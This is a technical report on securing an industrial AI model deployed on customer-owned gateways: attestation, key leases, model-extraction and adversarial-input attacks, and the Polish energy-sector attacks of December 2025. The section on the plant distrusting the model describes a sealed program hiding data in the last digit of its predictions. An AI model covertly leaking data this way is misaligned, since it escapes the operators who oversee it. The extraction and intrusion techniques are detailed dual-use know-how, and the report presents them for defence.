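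The fresh public key matters because Linux carries all these messages. If the server sent the model key to anyone who delivered valid evidence, malware in Linux could forward the evidence and keep the reply. With the fresh key pair, only the trusted program can decrypt the reply.

This works only if Linux can't obtain evidence containing its own public key. An ordinary TPM quote doesn't guarantee that, because Linux can also have the TPM sign arbitrary data. Attestation reports from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP avoid the problem by tying the data to the enclave or guest that requested the report. On a TrustZone gateway, the secure world's operating system has to do this, and the maker should check that it does.

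On-site servers are the closest to having this check as a standard product. At a conference in June, Harmon and Manohar (2026) of AMD and Microsoft demonstrated a setup that allows access to protected files only after attestation succeeds. It ran on Azure Local, Microsoft's platform for customers' own hardware.

A gateway can also get its key without a server. UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* explains that a TPM can seal a secret, releasing it only while certain registers hold approved values. The gateway can then restart after a power cut without a network connection. But the maker can't withdraw the key, so if someone finds a flaw in the approved software, the TPM will keep releasing the key to that software.

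Trusted Computing Group's *Securing Edge AI through trusted computing* (2025) describes a commercial system, SecEdge's SEC-TPM, that locks an encrypted application to one device. A separate trusted application verifies the encrypted one, decrypts it and loads it into main memory. A buyer should ask whether this memory is inside the TEE, because if it isn't, a software attacker can copy the model's weights from it.

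### Accelerators need their own evidence

Oesch and colleagues point out that measuring only the CPU provides no evidence about an attached accelerator, so if the model uses one, the device must prove the accelerator's state too. A graphics card has its own firmware, and altered firmware could copy the weights as soon as they arrive. The plant could also swap the card for a device that imitates it.

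Birkholz and colleagues use the term "composite device" for a device with several parts that each need checking. Their example is a large router with several slots. Each slot produces its own evidence, and a main slot, called the lead attester, collects all of it and adds a description of the router's layout. In a gateway with a graphics card, the protected software on the processor would be the lead attester.

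The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF, defines the messages between the processor and the card. The processor requests the card's certificate and checks that it leads back to the card's manufacturer. The processor then sends a nonce, which the card signs with the private key that belongs to the certificate. This proves that the card is not an imitation with a copied certificate. The card also sends signed measurements of its firmware and settings. Finally, the two agree on keys for an encrypted session, so that no one can read the weights from the connection as they travel to the card.

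A small NPU on the same chip as the processor usually has no certificate. Whether it can be trusted depends on the software that controls it, so the gateway has to measure that software and any firmware the software loads into the NPU. In ASGARD, for example, this would include the trusted part of the hypervisor and the guest with the NPU driver.

Reference values are harder to collect for industrial PCs, which often combine parts from several companies. Fedorkow and colleagues' procedure excludes devices that the user assembles from several vendors' parts. The IETF is developing CoRIM, a common format for reference values and endorsements, but it was still a draft in March 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. Until suppliers agree on a format, the compressor maker has to get the hashes from each of them or measure a gateway it trusts. If the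 model runs on the processor cores, the maker doesn't need hashes from the accelerator's vendor.

### Plants without a connection

Some plants allow no outside connection, and others lose theirs for days. In either case, a local verifier, such as a server in the plant's equipment room, can check the gateway. Fedorkow and colleagues also allow for devices that verify one another without a central server.

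A local verifier works well for the plant's own purposes, such as checking whether an intruder has changed the gateway's software. It is riskier for the compressor maker, because a plant that controls the verifier could add the hash of its own altered software to the reference values. The verifier would therefore also have to run in a TEE and prove its state to the maker before it received the model key and the list of approved hashes. The maker would then depend on the security of two machines at the plant.

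Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, proposes treating key release as a renewable lease. The lease ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. An offline gateway can't send fresh evidence to the maker, so its lease also needs a time limit. With a 30-day lease renewed daily, the gateway could keep running the model for at least 29 days after going offline.

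A time limit is hard to enforce. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock of their own and can't rely on an outside clock, which the plant could turn back. As an alternative, they suggest that a trusted server send out a new identifier at regular intervals, but an attacker who blocks or delays these messages can make it seem that no time has passed.

The trusted program could instead count its predictions. At one prediction a minute, a 30-day lease would allow 43,200. The program has to keep the count in storage that persists through restarts and that the plant can't reset, or the plant could get a new lease by unplugging the gateway.

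A lease limits only what unmodified software will do, so someone who has already copied the weights can keep using them after it expires. A shorter lease reduces the time that a gateway with a newly discovered flaw can keep loading the model, but it makes the plant more dependent on the connection and on the maker's goodwill. An attacker could also shut the model down by cutting the connection until the lease expires.

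### When a lease expires on a running machine

If the lease on the compressor model expires, the compressor should keep running. The model only gives warnings, so the gateway can erase the weights without affecting the controls. The control room must then see "no estimate available" and an alarm. If the screen keeps showing the last estimate, an operator could mistake an old "healthy" reading for a current one.

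An abrupt stop is rarely necessary. The gateway could warn the plant a week ahead, refuse new model versions after the expiry date, and erase the weights only after a grace period. The maker has a better reason to end the lease at once if fresh evidence shows altered software than if the gateway has just been out of contact.

The Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 began to expire in June 2026. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) lists several Windows IoT versions among those affected. A device without the new certificates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates, but it can no longer receive new protections for the start-up process, including additions to the deny list, so it becomes less secure over time. For a plant, this is much better than thousands of machines failing to start on the same day, although it also makes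 the problem easy to ignore.

The choice is harder if a model's output controls a valve or a breaker. For actions with serious or irreversible consequences, Microsoft's edge AI guidance calls for independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour. The end of a lease shouldn't remove such a model in the middle of an operation. The plant should either have a conventional controller that is ready to take over and has been tested with the model switched off, or agree with the maker that a lease can end only during a planned shutdown. If neither is possible, the plant shouldn't use a leased model for control.

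### Old measurements and new updates

A measurement describes a file as it was when the device loaded it. Fedorkow and colleagues define the goal of attestation as assurance that the software was unmodified "when the device started", and they leave continuous checks of running programs to other researchers. Linux can extend the record to programs that start later, but it measures their files and doesn't track later changes to them in memory. The GPU Rowhammer attack that changed one instruction in NVIDIA's math library would not change any start-up measurement.

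A nonce proves that the gateway signed the evidence today, but the gateway may have taken the measurements when it last restarted, perhaps eight months ago. Restarting it during planned maintenance helps because this clears changes that exist only in memory and produces new measurements. Even recent measurements don't show that the approved program calculated a particular prediction correctly. Showing that would require proof of execution.

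Legitimate updates cause the opposite problem, since they change the measurements of a healthy device. UAPI Group lists which registers change:

| Register | Legitimate change that alters it |
|---|---|
| PCR 0 | Firmware update |
| PCR 1 | Replacement of the processor, memory or other basic hardware |
| PCR 4 | Boot loader update |
| PCR 5 | New, changed or deleted disk partition |
| PCR 7 | New secure boot certificates, or switching secure boot on or off |

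Replacing the 2011 certificates therefore changes PCR 7 on a machine that receives the new ones. A key sealed to the old value becomes unavailable unless someone prepares for the change. The security company Eclypsium warns of a related problem in which Windows disk encryption sealed to PCR 7 requires a recovery key after a new motherboard or a firmware reset removes the new certificates. A remote gateway has no one on site to enter that key.

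The maker can avoid most of these lockouts by sending new reference values to the verifier before releasing an update. For sealed keys, UAPI Group describes a policy that accepts any register values signed with a chosen key, so the maker can approve a new version by signing its expected values.

A verifier that reads the log also needs fewer reference values than a TPM that compares fixed values. Suppose the maker approves three firmware versions, three boot loaders, four kernels and two versions of the model program. These can occur in 72 combinations, but the verifier needs only 12 hashes, one for each approved version, to check them all. When a version turns out to have a flaw, the verifier should remove its hash from the list. Whether a newly approved file is trustworthy depends on its provenance, which the hash can't show.

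### The secret behind the signature

This proof depends on the attestation key. An attacker who can sign with it, or with a false key that the verifier accepts, can replace the gateway's software and still pass attestation.

Some flaws of this kind can be fixed. In August 2026, AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* listed two flaws in the shared code behind its firmware TPMs. One of them (CVE-2026-6726) could let a local attacker with elevated privileges, such as the plant's administrator, obtain a certificate for a false attestation key and sign false evidence with it. The affected products include several Ryzen Embedded and EPYC Embedded processors, for which AMD released corrected firmware between 30 June and 31 July. Gateway manufacturers must still pass it on to their customers.

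EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, has a more lasting problem. Each chip contains a root secret and hashes it repeatedly to derive a separate signing key for each firmware version, with more repetitions for older versions. Because nobody can reverse a hash, an attacker who breaks into old firmware should be unable to calculate the key for a newer version. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret using only software. Anyone who has it can calculate the key for every version and forge a valid attestation report for any of them.

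If the compressor maker's model ran on such a server, the plant could run the maker's software without protection and send a forged report showing an approved guest and the latest firmware. The maker's server would then release the key, and the plant could copy the weights.

The attack requires administrator control of the server and the ability to rewrite its firmware, which many servers allow through their remote management controller. It doesn't require a laboratory or opening the case. A plant that owns the server has enough access to carry out the attack.

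Each chip has a different root secret, so extracting one doesn't expose every Milan server. But if a verifier accepts any genuine Milan processor, an attacker needs the secret from only one, which could come from a second-hand server. A list of approved chips prevents this but doesn't help if the plant extracts the secret from a chip on the list.

AMD and the researchers disagree about how much remains to be done. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step of the attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021. AMD also told Shen and Qin that one of its experts saw no need to act on the second step, because it depends on the first. But the chip's start-up code is permanent and still accepts the old firmware. A remote verifier was supposed to notice the old version in the attestation report, but someone with the root secret can forge the version too. Installing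 new firmware afterwards doesn't help, because the attacker still has the secret.

AMD's position is reasonable for a company that owns its server, keeps the firmware up to date and prevents others from changing it, but it doesn't help the compressor maker.

Shen and Qin ran the full attack on EPYC 7413 processors. AMD's bulletin on the attack's first step also covers the EPYC 7003 Embedded series, which manufacturers may use in industrial servers. The maker should not release its model to any of these processors on a customer's premises, even if the attestation report lists recent firmware. Newer processors avoid this attack, but researchers have also forged attestations for newer servers with keys they obtained using a memory interposer.

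## What can still go wrong when the isolation holds?

Suppose the TEE on the compressor maker's gateway has no flaws, nobody can forge its attestation, and the readable weights never leave secure memory. The model still takes its readings from outside the TEE, sends its results back out, and runs only when Linux calls it. An attacker can interfere at each of these points without reading any protected memory.

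### From the sensor to the control room

A transmitter on the compressor's cylinder converts pressure into an electrical signal, and the PLC turns the signal into a number. The protocol converter reads the number over Modbus, and Linux passes it to the trusted program, which prepares the readings and runs the model to predict valve life. Linux then sends the prediction to the control room.

If the plant wants to hide an overload from the maker, it can adjust the pressure transmitter to read 10 percent low. Every later step then correctly processes a false number. A signature on the reading would prove only which device sent it. Microsoft similarly notes that a signature on a document retrieved by a language model shows where the content came from, but not that it is safe to use. A better check is to compare physically related readings. Compressing gas to a higher pressure takes more power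 and makes the gas hotter, so the plant would also have to falsify the motor current and the valve temperature, and keep all three readings consistent.

An attacker running software in the converter or in Linux can also change the number after it leaves the PLC, because standard Modbus messages are not signed.

Adversarial inputs may need only small changes, because a model reads many values at once and the effects add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 1,000 vibration readings by a weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 3. If the weights have an average size of 0.5, an attacker can lower the total by 5 by shifting every reading by just 0.01, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. This suppresses the alarm if the original total was 8 or less, and no single reading looks unusual.

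An attacker who has the weights can calculate these shifts directly, and one who doesn't can try small changes and keep those that move the answer in the right direction. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed a 2023 attack that succeeded 99 percent of the time with 77 queries and a 2024 attack that succeeded 67 percent of the time against ten real-world apps. Both targeted models on phones. Making such precise changes to a compressor's physical vibration would be much harder than editing the numbers in Linux.

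The trusted program must also prepare the readings, for example by scaling them or converting vibration into a frequency spectrum. A designer short of secure memory might leave this work to Linux. An attacker could then halve the scale, and the model would receive vibration readings at half their true value. The same review lists a 2023 attack that tampered with preprocessing in 320 apps built on Google's ML Kit and succeeded in 82 percent of cases. The preprocessing code therefore belongs inside the TEE, and the gateway should measure it along with the model.

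Malware in Linux can change a prediction of 90 hours to 1,900 hours on its way to the control room. The trusted program can prevent this by signing each result together with a counter, which also stops the attacker from resending yesterday's result. Something outside the gateway's Linux has to check the signature, such as the control room's server.

If the model's output triggers an action, Microsoft recommends a separate program that permits only listed actions and limits their size and frequency. On the compressor, it might allow load reductions of up to 5 percent, once an hour. A misled model could still reduce production unnecessarily, but it couldn't trigger a sudden shutdown or raise the load.

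### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction, in which the query attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers, works even against a perfect TEE. The TEE protects the weights, but a thief mainly wants the model's behavior, and every answer reveals a little of it. Computation on encrypted data has the same problem. Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026) point out in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* that encryption hides the inputs and parameters during the calculation, but the answer, once decrypted, reveals as much as it would have without encryption.

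The attacker needs access to the model, some realistic inputs and a rough idea of the model's type. The plant operator has all three, since it owns the site where the gateway runs and has years of its own sensor readings.

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, copied small models that sort rows of measurements into classes. Their attack starts with a few example inputs per class and has three phases:

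1. It mixes and alters the examples to produce new inputs that differ from one another but remain realistic.
2. It takes pairs of inputs that got different answers and searches between them for the point where the answer changes. If 40 bar gives "healthy" and 56 bar gives "worn", eight halvings narrow the boundary down to about 0.06 bar.
3. It changes one measurement at a time, using values close to those that divide the attacker's own data into quarters.

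An attacker used at most 1,000 queries to copy a random forest that chooses among 17 crops from seven soil and weather measurements. The copy agreed with the original on 91.3 percent of new inputs. Other models were harder to copy, and agreement reached only 49.6 percent for a decision tree that recognises handwritten digits. The attacker saw the probability of every class and knew the model's type, so these results don't directly apply to a service that returns only a label.

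Magara and colleagues also tested whether explanations help an attacker copy a model. A maintenance product might show an operator that valve temperature contributed most to an alarm. Ranking measurements in this way made no difference on average. LIME, a common explanation method, also returns threshold values for each measurement, and these improved the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But withholding the thresholds achieves little, because they come from the spread of the data and attackers could calculate equally useful ones from their own readings.

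Explanations that state what would have changed the answer are riskier. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal used such explanations to make provably perfect copies of models built from decision trees (*From Counterfactuals to Trees*, 2025). The compressor maker could reasonably show which reading mattered most, but if its model uses decision trees, it should avoid answering "what would have cleared this alarm?"

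There is less evidence for neural networks on machine data. Trieu and colleagues attacked a network trained on FordA, a two-class set of engine-noise recordings. They assumed that an intruder had taken over an edge device, collected its sensor traces and could see only the labels. The smaller attack took about 400 queries and the larger about 800, if they used the standard test set of 1,320 recordings. The copies were right about 57 and 62 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for the original. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the original was mediocre and the copies were poor. The attack was also simple, and a more careful one would probably do better. *Model Privacy* (2025) gives a reason to expect this, though for text, as it reports rebuilding language classifiers to similar accuracy with queries equal in number to 5 percent of the original training examples.

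Trieu and colleagues trained their networks with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one record. They suggest that this also hinders copying, but their figures only weakly support that. With the least noise, the original was about 15 points more accurate than the smaller attack's copy. The gap shrank to about 5 points with the most noise, because the noise had lowered the original's accuracy to about 60 percent.

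### Recovering the weights themselves

Some attackers can go beyond imitating a model and calculate its weights. In networks that use ReLU, the output changes linearly with the input until a neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope. An attacker who locates enough of these slope changes can calculate the weights that produce them.

Ito, Miura and Todo copied trained neural networks using only the labels the networks returned (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, September 2026). The networks were small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. For each six-layer network, the researchers collected 400,000 points where a bend in the network's function met the boundary between two labels.

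In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, to about ten decimal places. Using only the labels the network returned, they needed about 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack on the same layers needed about 160 million because it used the network's raw output scores. The compressor model outputs a figure in hours, which reveals more than a label does.

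How fast the gateway returns predictions determines whether these attacks are practical. The table compares its normal rate of one prediction a minute with one every 5 milliseconds, which its accelerator might be able to reach. The table excludes the attacker's computing time.

| Attack | Queries | At one a minute | At 5 milliseconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTPURSE, approximate copy | 1,000 | 17 hours | 5 seconds |
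| First layer of a small network, from labels (Chen and colleagues) | 21 million | 39 years | 29 hours |
| LeNet-5 convolutional layers, from raw scores | 160 million | about 300 years | 9 days |
| LeNet-5 convolutional layers, from labels (Chen and colleagues) | 2.1 billion | about 4,000 years | 4 months |

Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers, and gets answers calculated with high precision, which a quantised model does not provide. Depth is another obstacle. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that if a neuron is almost always on, the chance of seeing it switch can shrink exponentially as the network gets deeper. The paper also proposes a workaround, used by Ito and colleagues, that recovers the missing weights from later layers.

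The compressor maker need not worry much about someone recovering the model exactly, as long as the gateway limits how fast it answers. That limit protects much less against approximate copying, because normal operation produces 1,440 predictions a day.

### Counting queries and proving results with VECODI

A query limit works only if the plant can't reset the counter, and anyone relying on a prediction also needs evidence of how the device produced it. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) provides both the protected counter and the evidence on microcontrollers with TrustZone-M. Such a chip could sit inside a smart vibration sensor on the compressor.

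On these chips, any malware can read a model kept in the normal world. The secure world often has too little memory for the model, and a flaw in the large library that runs the model there could expose the device's keys. VECODI therefore creates a third environment, called Shangri-La, in normal-world memory, and the secure world controls what can use that memory and when.

Before delivery, the model's maker installs the program and an encrypted model, and gives the secure world the decryption key. The maker also signs an authorisation that names the customer's key and the number of predictions the customer may make. A prediction then works as follows:

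1. At the start of a session, the secure world checks the program's hash, marks its memory as secure and decrypts the private weights into it.
2. The customer sends a signed request with a number higher than the last one used. The secure world checks the signature, the number and the remaining allowance.
3. The secure world turns off interrupts, so that no other code can run on the chip's single core. It then opens the program's memory to the normal world and starts the program.
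4. The program reads the sensor, runs the network and returns the result.
5. The secure world erases the program's working memory, closes the rest to the normal world again and records the number used.
6. It signs the result together with the program, the model's identifier, the request's settings and the number.

The program runs with normal-world privileges, so a flaw in it can't expose the secure world. The design also requires a DMA controller whose access the secure world can restrict, because turning off interrupts doesn't stop the controller.

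The signature in the last step is a proof of execution. Unlike ordinary attestation, it shows that a particular program ran from start to finish, used a particular model, took its own reading from the sensor connection, and produced this result. The control room can check the proof without seeing the reading, which helps if an outside company does the checking. But the proof can't show that the sensor was measuring the right thing. If someone cools the temperature probe or feeds a recorded signal into its cable, VECODI will still produce a valid proof for a result based on a false reading.

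The researchers built VECODI on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board with a 110-megahertz Cortex-M33 processor. The board had 192 kilobytes of working memory for the normal world and 64 for the secure world. Their image classifier took up 76 kilobytes, too much to fit in the secure world.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Trusted code with the whole program in the secure world | 34,865 lines |
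| Trusted code with VECODI | 1,523 lines, or 95.64% less |
| Prediction without protection | 1,160.93 ms |
| Prediction with VECODI | 1,161.76 ms, or 0.83 ms more |
| Signing the proof | 230.38 ms more |

The small trusted computing base (TCB) is the more important result, because it stays the same whatever model or sensor the maker adds. But the 1,523 lines cover only VECODI's own functions, which rely on Trusted Firmware-M, the larger secure-world software that the prototype extends. The 0.83 milliseconds exclude the signature, on the grounds that any design with authenticated results would need one. With the signature included, a prediction with proof takes about 1.4 seconds.

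The team also tried one attack of each kind. The hardware blocked an attempt to read the private weights and another to overwrite the program. The secure world rejected a repeated request, a request that exceeded the allowance and a request for the wrong model.

In these tests, only the network's last three layers were private. The rest were stored unencrypted in flash memory, where a thief with a similar public model could exploit them. VECODI can also encrypt the whole model, which would be safer and should fit in the board's normal-world memory.

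Kiri and colleagues leave the choice of query limit to the model's maker. For a sensor that reports every minute, no limit that permits normal use would stop a 1,000-query attack. Limiting the model to one prediction an hour would stretch the attack to six weeks. Reading the sensor inside the protected program probably helps more, because the attacker then has to produce each input as a physical signal instead of typing in chosen numbers. The example gateway lacks that advantage because its readings arrive from the PLC through Linux.

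VECODI assumes that the secure world's code has no flaws, and it treats side channels, fault injection, invasive hardware changes and denial of service as out of scope. Turning off interrupts also keeps the chip from responding to anything else for more than a second. A vibration sensor can tolerate that delay, but a controller with a one-millisecond loop can't.

### When the plant distrusts the model

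All these measures protect the maker's model or the results. The plant's operator is concerned about the sealed program itself, because it reads the plant's pressures, temperatures and running hours, and the operator can't inspect it. Attestation can confirm that the program is the one the maker approved, but the operator may not trust what the maker approved. VECODI's program can even read the rest of the normal world's memory while it runs.

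In *Protect Data Confidentiality for On-device Machine Learning through Split Inference*, Wang and Habib address the risk that a model covertly leaks its user's data. They run the first layer of an image classifier, MobileNet V1, in one enclave and the last layer in another, leaving the layers between them unprotected. The application encrypts its data for the first enclave and receives an encrypted answer from the second, so the unprotected layers have access to neither the original input nor the final answer. Each enclave contains only a few standard operations, so someone can inspect them for hidden leaks and then use attestation to check that they haven't changed.

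Wang and Habib measured slowdowns of 71 to 430 percent on an emulated RISC-V computer, so the figures on real hardware could be quite different.

The security argument doesn't suit the compressor well. It assumes the attacker doesn't know the weights of the first and last layers, which makes the data passing through the middle layers hard to interpret. But the compressor maker trained the first and last layers, so if it received the middle layers' data, it could try to reconstruct the plant's readings. Split Inference also assumes an attacker who observes data but doesn't tamper with anything, and it leaves most of the weights readable, which the maker would refuse. It would suit a plant that uses a public model and worries about malware or a library that leaks data in the software around it.

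A simpler way for the plant to stop a program from sending data to its maker is to limit its network access. The plant can use a firewall to block all traffic from the gateway except the summary to the service centre and the messages for key release. The firewall should be outside the gateway, because code in TrustZone's secure world may be able to bypass Linux and use the network hardware directly.

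The summary can still carry hidden data. Suppose the program sends the maker a prediction such as "1,347 hours" every minute. Nobody would notice if the last digit were wrong, so the program could use that digit to encode about 3.3 bits of other information in each message. That is roughly 600 bytes a day, more than enough to report the compressor's load for every hour.

The plant can shrink this channel by sending one summary a day, rounding the figure to the nearest 100 hours, and keeping the full detail in its own control room. It can also insist that the maker sign the summary but not encrypt it, so that the signature prevents changes and the plant can read everything that leaves. Key-release messages are harder to inspect because they contain random-looking values, but the plant can limit how often the gateway sends them.

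### Why a TEE can't keep the model running

Malware in Linux can keep the compressor model from running by never calling it, which doesn't require defeating the TEE. The model also needs power, fresh readings and a way to send its results, and the untrusted side usually controls all of these.

Designers have good reason to leave control of processor time outside the protected environment. If a hypervisor couldn't take a processor core back from a protected guest, any faulty or malicious guest could freeze the whole machine. TrustZone allows a partial exception. A chip can give the secure world its own timer, which interrupts Linux at regular intervals so that the trusted program gets processor time even if Linux doesn't call it. The program still can't make Linux deliver the readings, and no software can stop someone from unplugging the device.

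An attacker can also slow the model down without stopping it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe inputs and workloads designed to increase computation, and list one attack that drained 25 percent of a phone's battery. A gateway on mains power would instead run hot or deliver its predictions late.

Some protections create new ways to stop the model. An intruder who steals the plant's signing key could use up a VECODI allowance and leave the plant without predictions until the maker authorised more. One request is enough in the published algorithm, because the secure world accepts any number higher than the last and records it as the amount used. A safer version would accept only the next number in sequence.

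A TEE can't prevent interruptions, which makes it a poor fit for OT's priorities, but it can make them visible. If the trusted program signs a numbered message every minute, the control room can raise an alarm after three are missing, and malware can't fill the gap with old messages. The alarm doesn't show whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or a loose cable, so the plant's conventional monitoring has to take over in every case.

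## What did attackers do when they reached real energy gateways?

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers set out to destroy control equipment at wind and solar farms across Poland. At least 30 farms lost contact with their regional grid operators but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, described the attackers' methods a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, added that the same campaign had stopped a steam turbine at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents.

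These were software attackers, who worked over networks and never had to touch a device. They aimed to disrupt operations, and continued operation is the asset that a TEE protects least. Neither report describes an attack on an AI model. The only AI in either report is a language model that probably wrote part of the script the attackers used to destroy files at a manufacturing company the same day.

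### How the farms lost contact

Each farm feeds its electricity into the grid through a substation that usually has no staff. An RTU in the substation reports to the grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. A FortiGate device is both the firewall and the VPN server that engineers use to connect remotely.

At every affected farm, the VPN accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough to log in. CERT Polska couldn't establish exactly how the attackers got in, because the attackers had reset the FortiGate devices and erased the logs. Some of the devices had known flaws for long periods, including ones that let an outsider run code. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many of them.

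Many farms had divided their networks into segments, but the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that controlled access to those segments. They probably used these rights to find a VPN account that could reach every segment. Without such an account, they could have changed the firewall's settings to give themselves the same access.

Once inside, they disabled several kinds of equipment:

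| Device | How the attackers logged in | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi RTU560 | Default account on the web interface | Loaded corrupted firmware |
| Mikronika RTU | Default password for a root account, over SSH (a remote command line) | Ran a command to delete all files |
| Hitachi Relion 650 protection relay, in two cases | Default account for file transfers | Deleted files the relay needs to run |
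| Computers with Mikronika operator screens | Default administrator password | Ran DynoWiper, a program that overwrites and deletes files |
| Moxa serial device servers, which connect serial equipment to the network | Default password on the web interface | Reset them, changed the password and set an unreachable address |

The damage to the RTUs cut off remote monitoring and control. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

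The attackers had automated at least some of this work and went through each network's addresses in ascending order. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* explains that this works well against small energy sites because they often share a standard configuration, depend on remote access and have little money for security. An attack that succeeds at one site can therefore be repeated at others. A compressor maker that installs identical gateways at many customers' plants gives attackers the same opportunity.

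Some of the operator-screen computers had a non-default administrator password. The attackers tried and failed to break it, and left those computers undamaged. This is the closest the reports come to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that changing the default password would have protected many of the other devices.

SecurityWeek's *Default ICS Credentials Exploited in Destructive Attack on Polish Energy Facilities* reports that Mikronika's security chief said the attackers had used only default credentials, and that Hitachi blamed poor "cyber-hygiene" around its devices. CERT Polska's findings support these explanations, though manufacturers have an obvious interest in blaming their customers' settings. The manufacturers could still have made it harder to leave default credentials in place. The Teltonika router at one of the wind farms, for example, requires its owner to change the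 default password at the first login.

Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, while Dragos named Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm. In July 2026, the UK and the EU attributed the attack to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026). If that attribution is right, a state intelligence service did not need sophisticated techniques at these farms.

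### The signature check that nobody switched on

To disable the RTU560 controllers, the attackers took a copy of Hitachi's firmware and inserted 240 bytes, all with the value 0xFF, at the point where the program starts. The processor can't execute these bytes, so it faults, restarts and reaches them again. The file was labelled version 13.5.3.0, which none of the affected farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained it somewhere else.

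A signature check before installation is designed to catch such a file, because changing even one byte makes the manufacturer's signature invalid. Hitachi introduced this check, called secure update, in version 13.2.1, but owners had to switch it on. It was off on every affected controller that supported it.

The controllers ran four firmware versions, from 12.6.6.0 to 13.5.2.0. Judging by the version numbers, only the newest included secure update, so owners of the others would have had to upgrade before they could turn it on. CERT Polska doesn't say how many controllers ran each version, so it's impossible to tell how many a change of settings could have protected. Semiconductor Engineering's *Learnings From The Polish Energy Sector Attacks*, an article that promotes Keysight's security services, argues that secure update could have prevented the attack on the RTUs. But it mentions only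 version 13.5.2, for which the argument is strongest.

Even on that version, turning on secure update might not have stopped the attackers. A flaw, CVE-2024-2617, lets a user with the right permissions install unsigned firmware anyway. CERT Polska says the attackers could have used this flaw if secure update had been on, and that Hitachi fixed it in version 13.7.7.

Hitachi's description is narrower. According to the vulnerability record published by GCVE (2024), which Hitachi last updated in March 2026, the bypass works unless secure update is on in all of the RTU's communication units (CMUs). By this description, an owner who had missed even one unit would have been exposed to this flaw.

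CISA's January 2025 advisory, *Hitachi Energy RTU500 Series Product*, also advises owners to switch on the feature in every unit, but it recommends version 13.6.1. Because the recommended versions differ, the cautious choice is to install 13.7.7 or later and check every unit.

The flaw affects versions 13.5.1 to 13.5.3, which include the newest firmware at the farms. It had been public for 20 months before the attack. The attackers also had the necessary permissions, because the default account they used could replace firmware. They didn't need the flaw, because no signature check blocked them.

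### From a wind farm to a heating plant

The attackers also used one of the wind farms to reach the heating plant. Both sites had equipment on a private APN that the grid operator ran to communicate with RTUs. A private APN is a closed part of a mobile network that devices join with special SIM cards.

The grid operator required its messages to travel between the wind farm's cellular router and the RTU over a serial cable, which makes it harder for someone who breaks into a substation to attack the grid operator's network. The farm complied, but the router also had an Ethernet connection to the farm's network, and anyone who could reach the router from there could try to log in as its administrator. The grid operator's requirements didn't cover the Ethernet interface.

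CERT Polska reconstructed the route as follows:

1. The attackers entered the wind farm's network through the VPN and logged in to the router, a Teltonika RUTX50, over SSH. The installer had replaced the default password. CERT Polska couldn't determine whether the attackers had obtained the new one or exploited a flaw.
2. From 18 December, they used the router to scan the private network, which allowed any device to connect to any other.
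3. They found a WAGO PFC200 controller at the heating plant. Its web administration page was open to the private network and still had the default password.
4. They probably used this page to switch on SSH, and then tunnelled through the controller into the plant's OT network.
5. They explored the network for a week. They failed to log in to the plant's firewall but connected to three Siemens PLCs on Christmas Day.
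6. On 29 December, they stopped Siemens PLCs and set passwords that prevented the operators from restarting or reprogramming them.

WAGO sells the PFC200 as a PLC, but here it served as the gateway between the plant's control equipment and the grid operator's network. When the Siemens PLCs stopped, the steam turbine and the process water treatment system stopped too. The attackers also reset seven Moxa serial device servers and three network switches.

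The operators began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the PLCs and reloaded the control programs from backups, which kept the outage short. Customers did not lose heat or electricity. The resets also erased the PLCs' logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them.

The attackers left at about 10:10, after corrupting the WAGO controller's storage so that it could no longer start. CERT Polska examined the controller in a laboratory but recovered no useful data. The attackers had also reset the Teltonika router, but its older software kept a record of events through a reset, and this record showed their logins.

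CERT Polska knows of no earlier case in which an attacker entered an OT network through a private APN. The setting that let devices connect freely to each other was common among the Polish organisations it surveyed, and it believes the same is true in other countries. It recommends blocking connections between devices on private APNs, and trusting these networks no more than the internet if the plant can't verify their security.

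### Which protections would have changed the outcome?

CERT Polska gives recommendations but doesn't analyse how each protection would have affected the attack. The judgements in this part are this report's inferences from CERT Polska's account.

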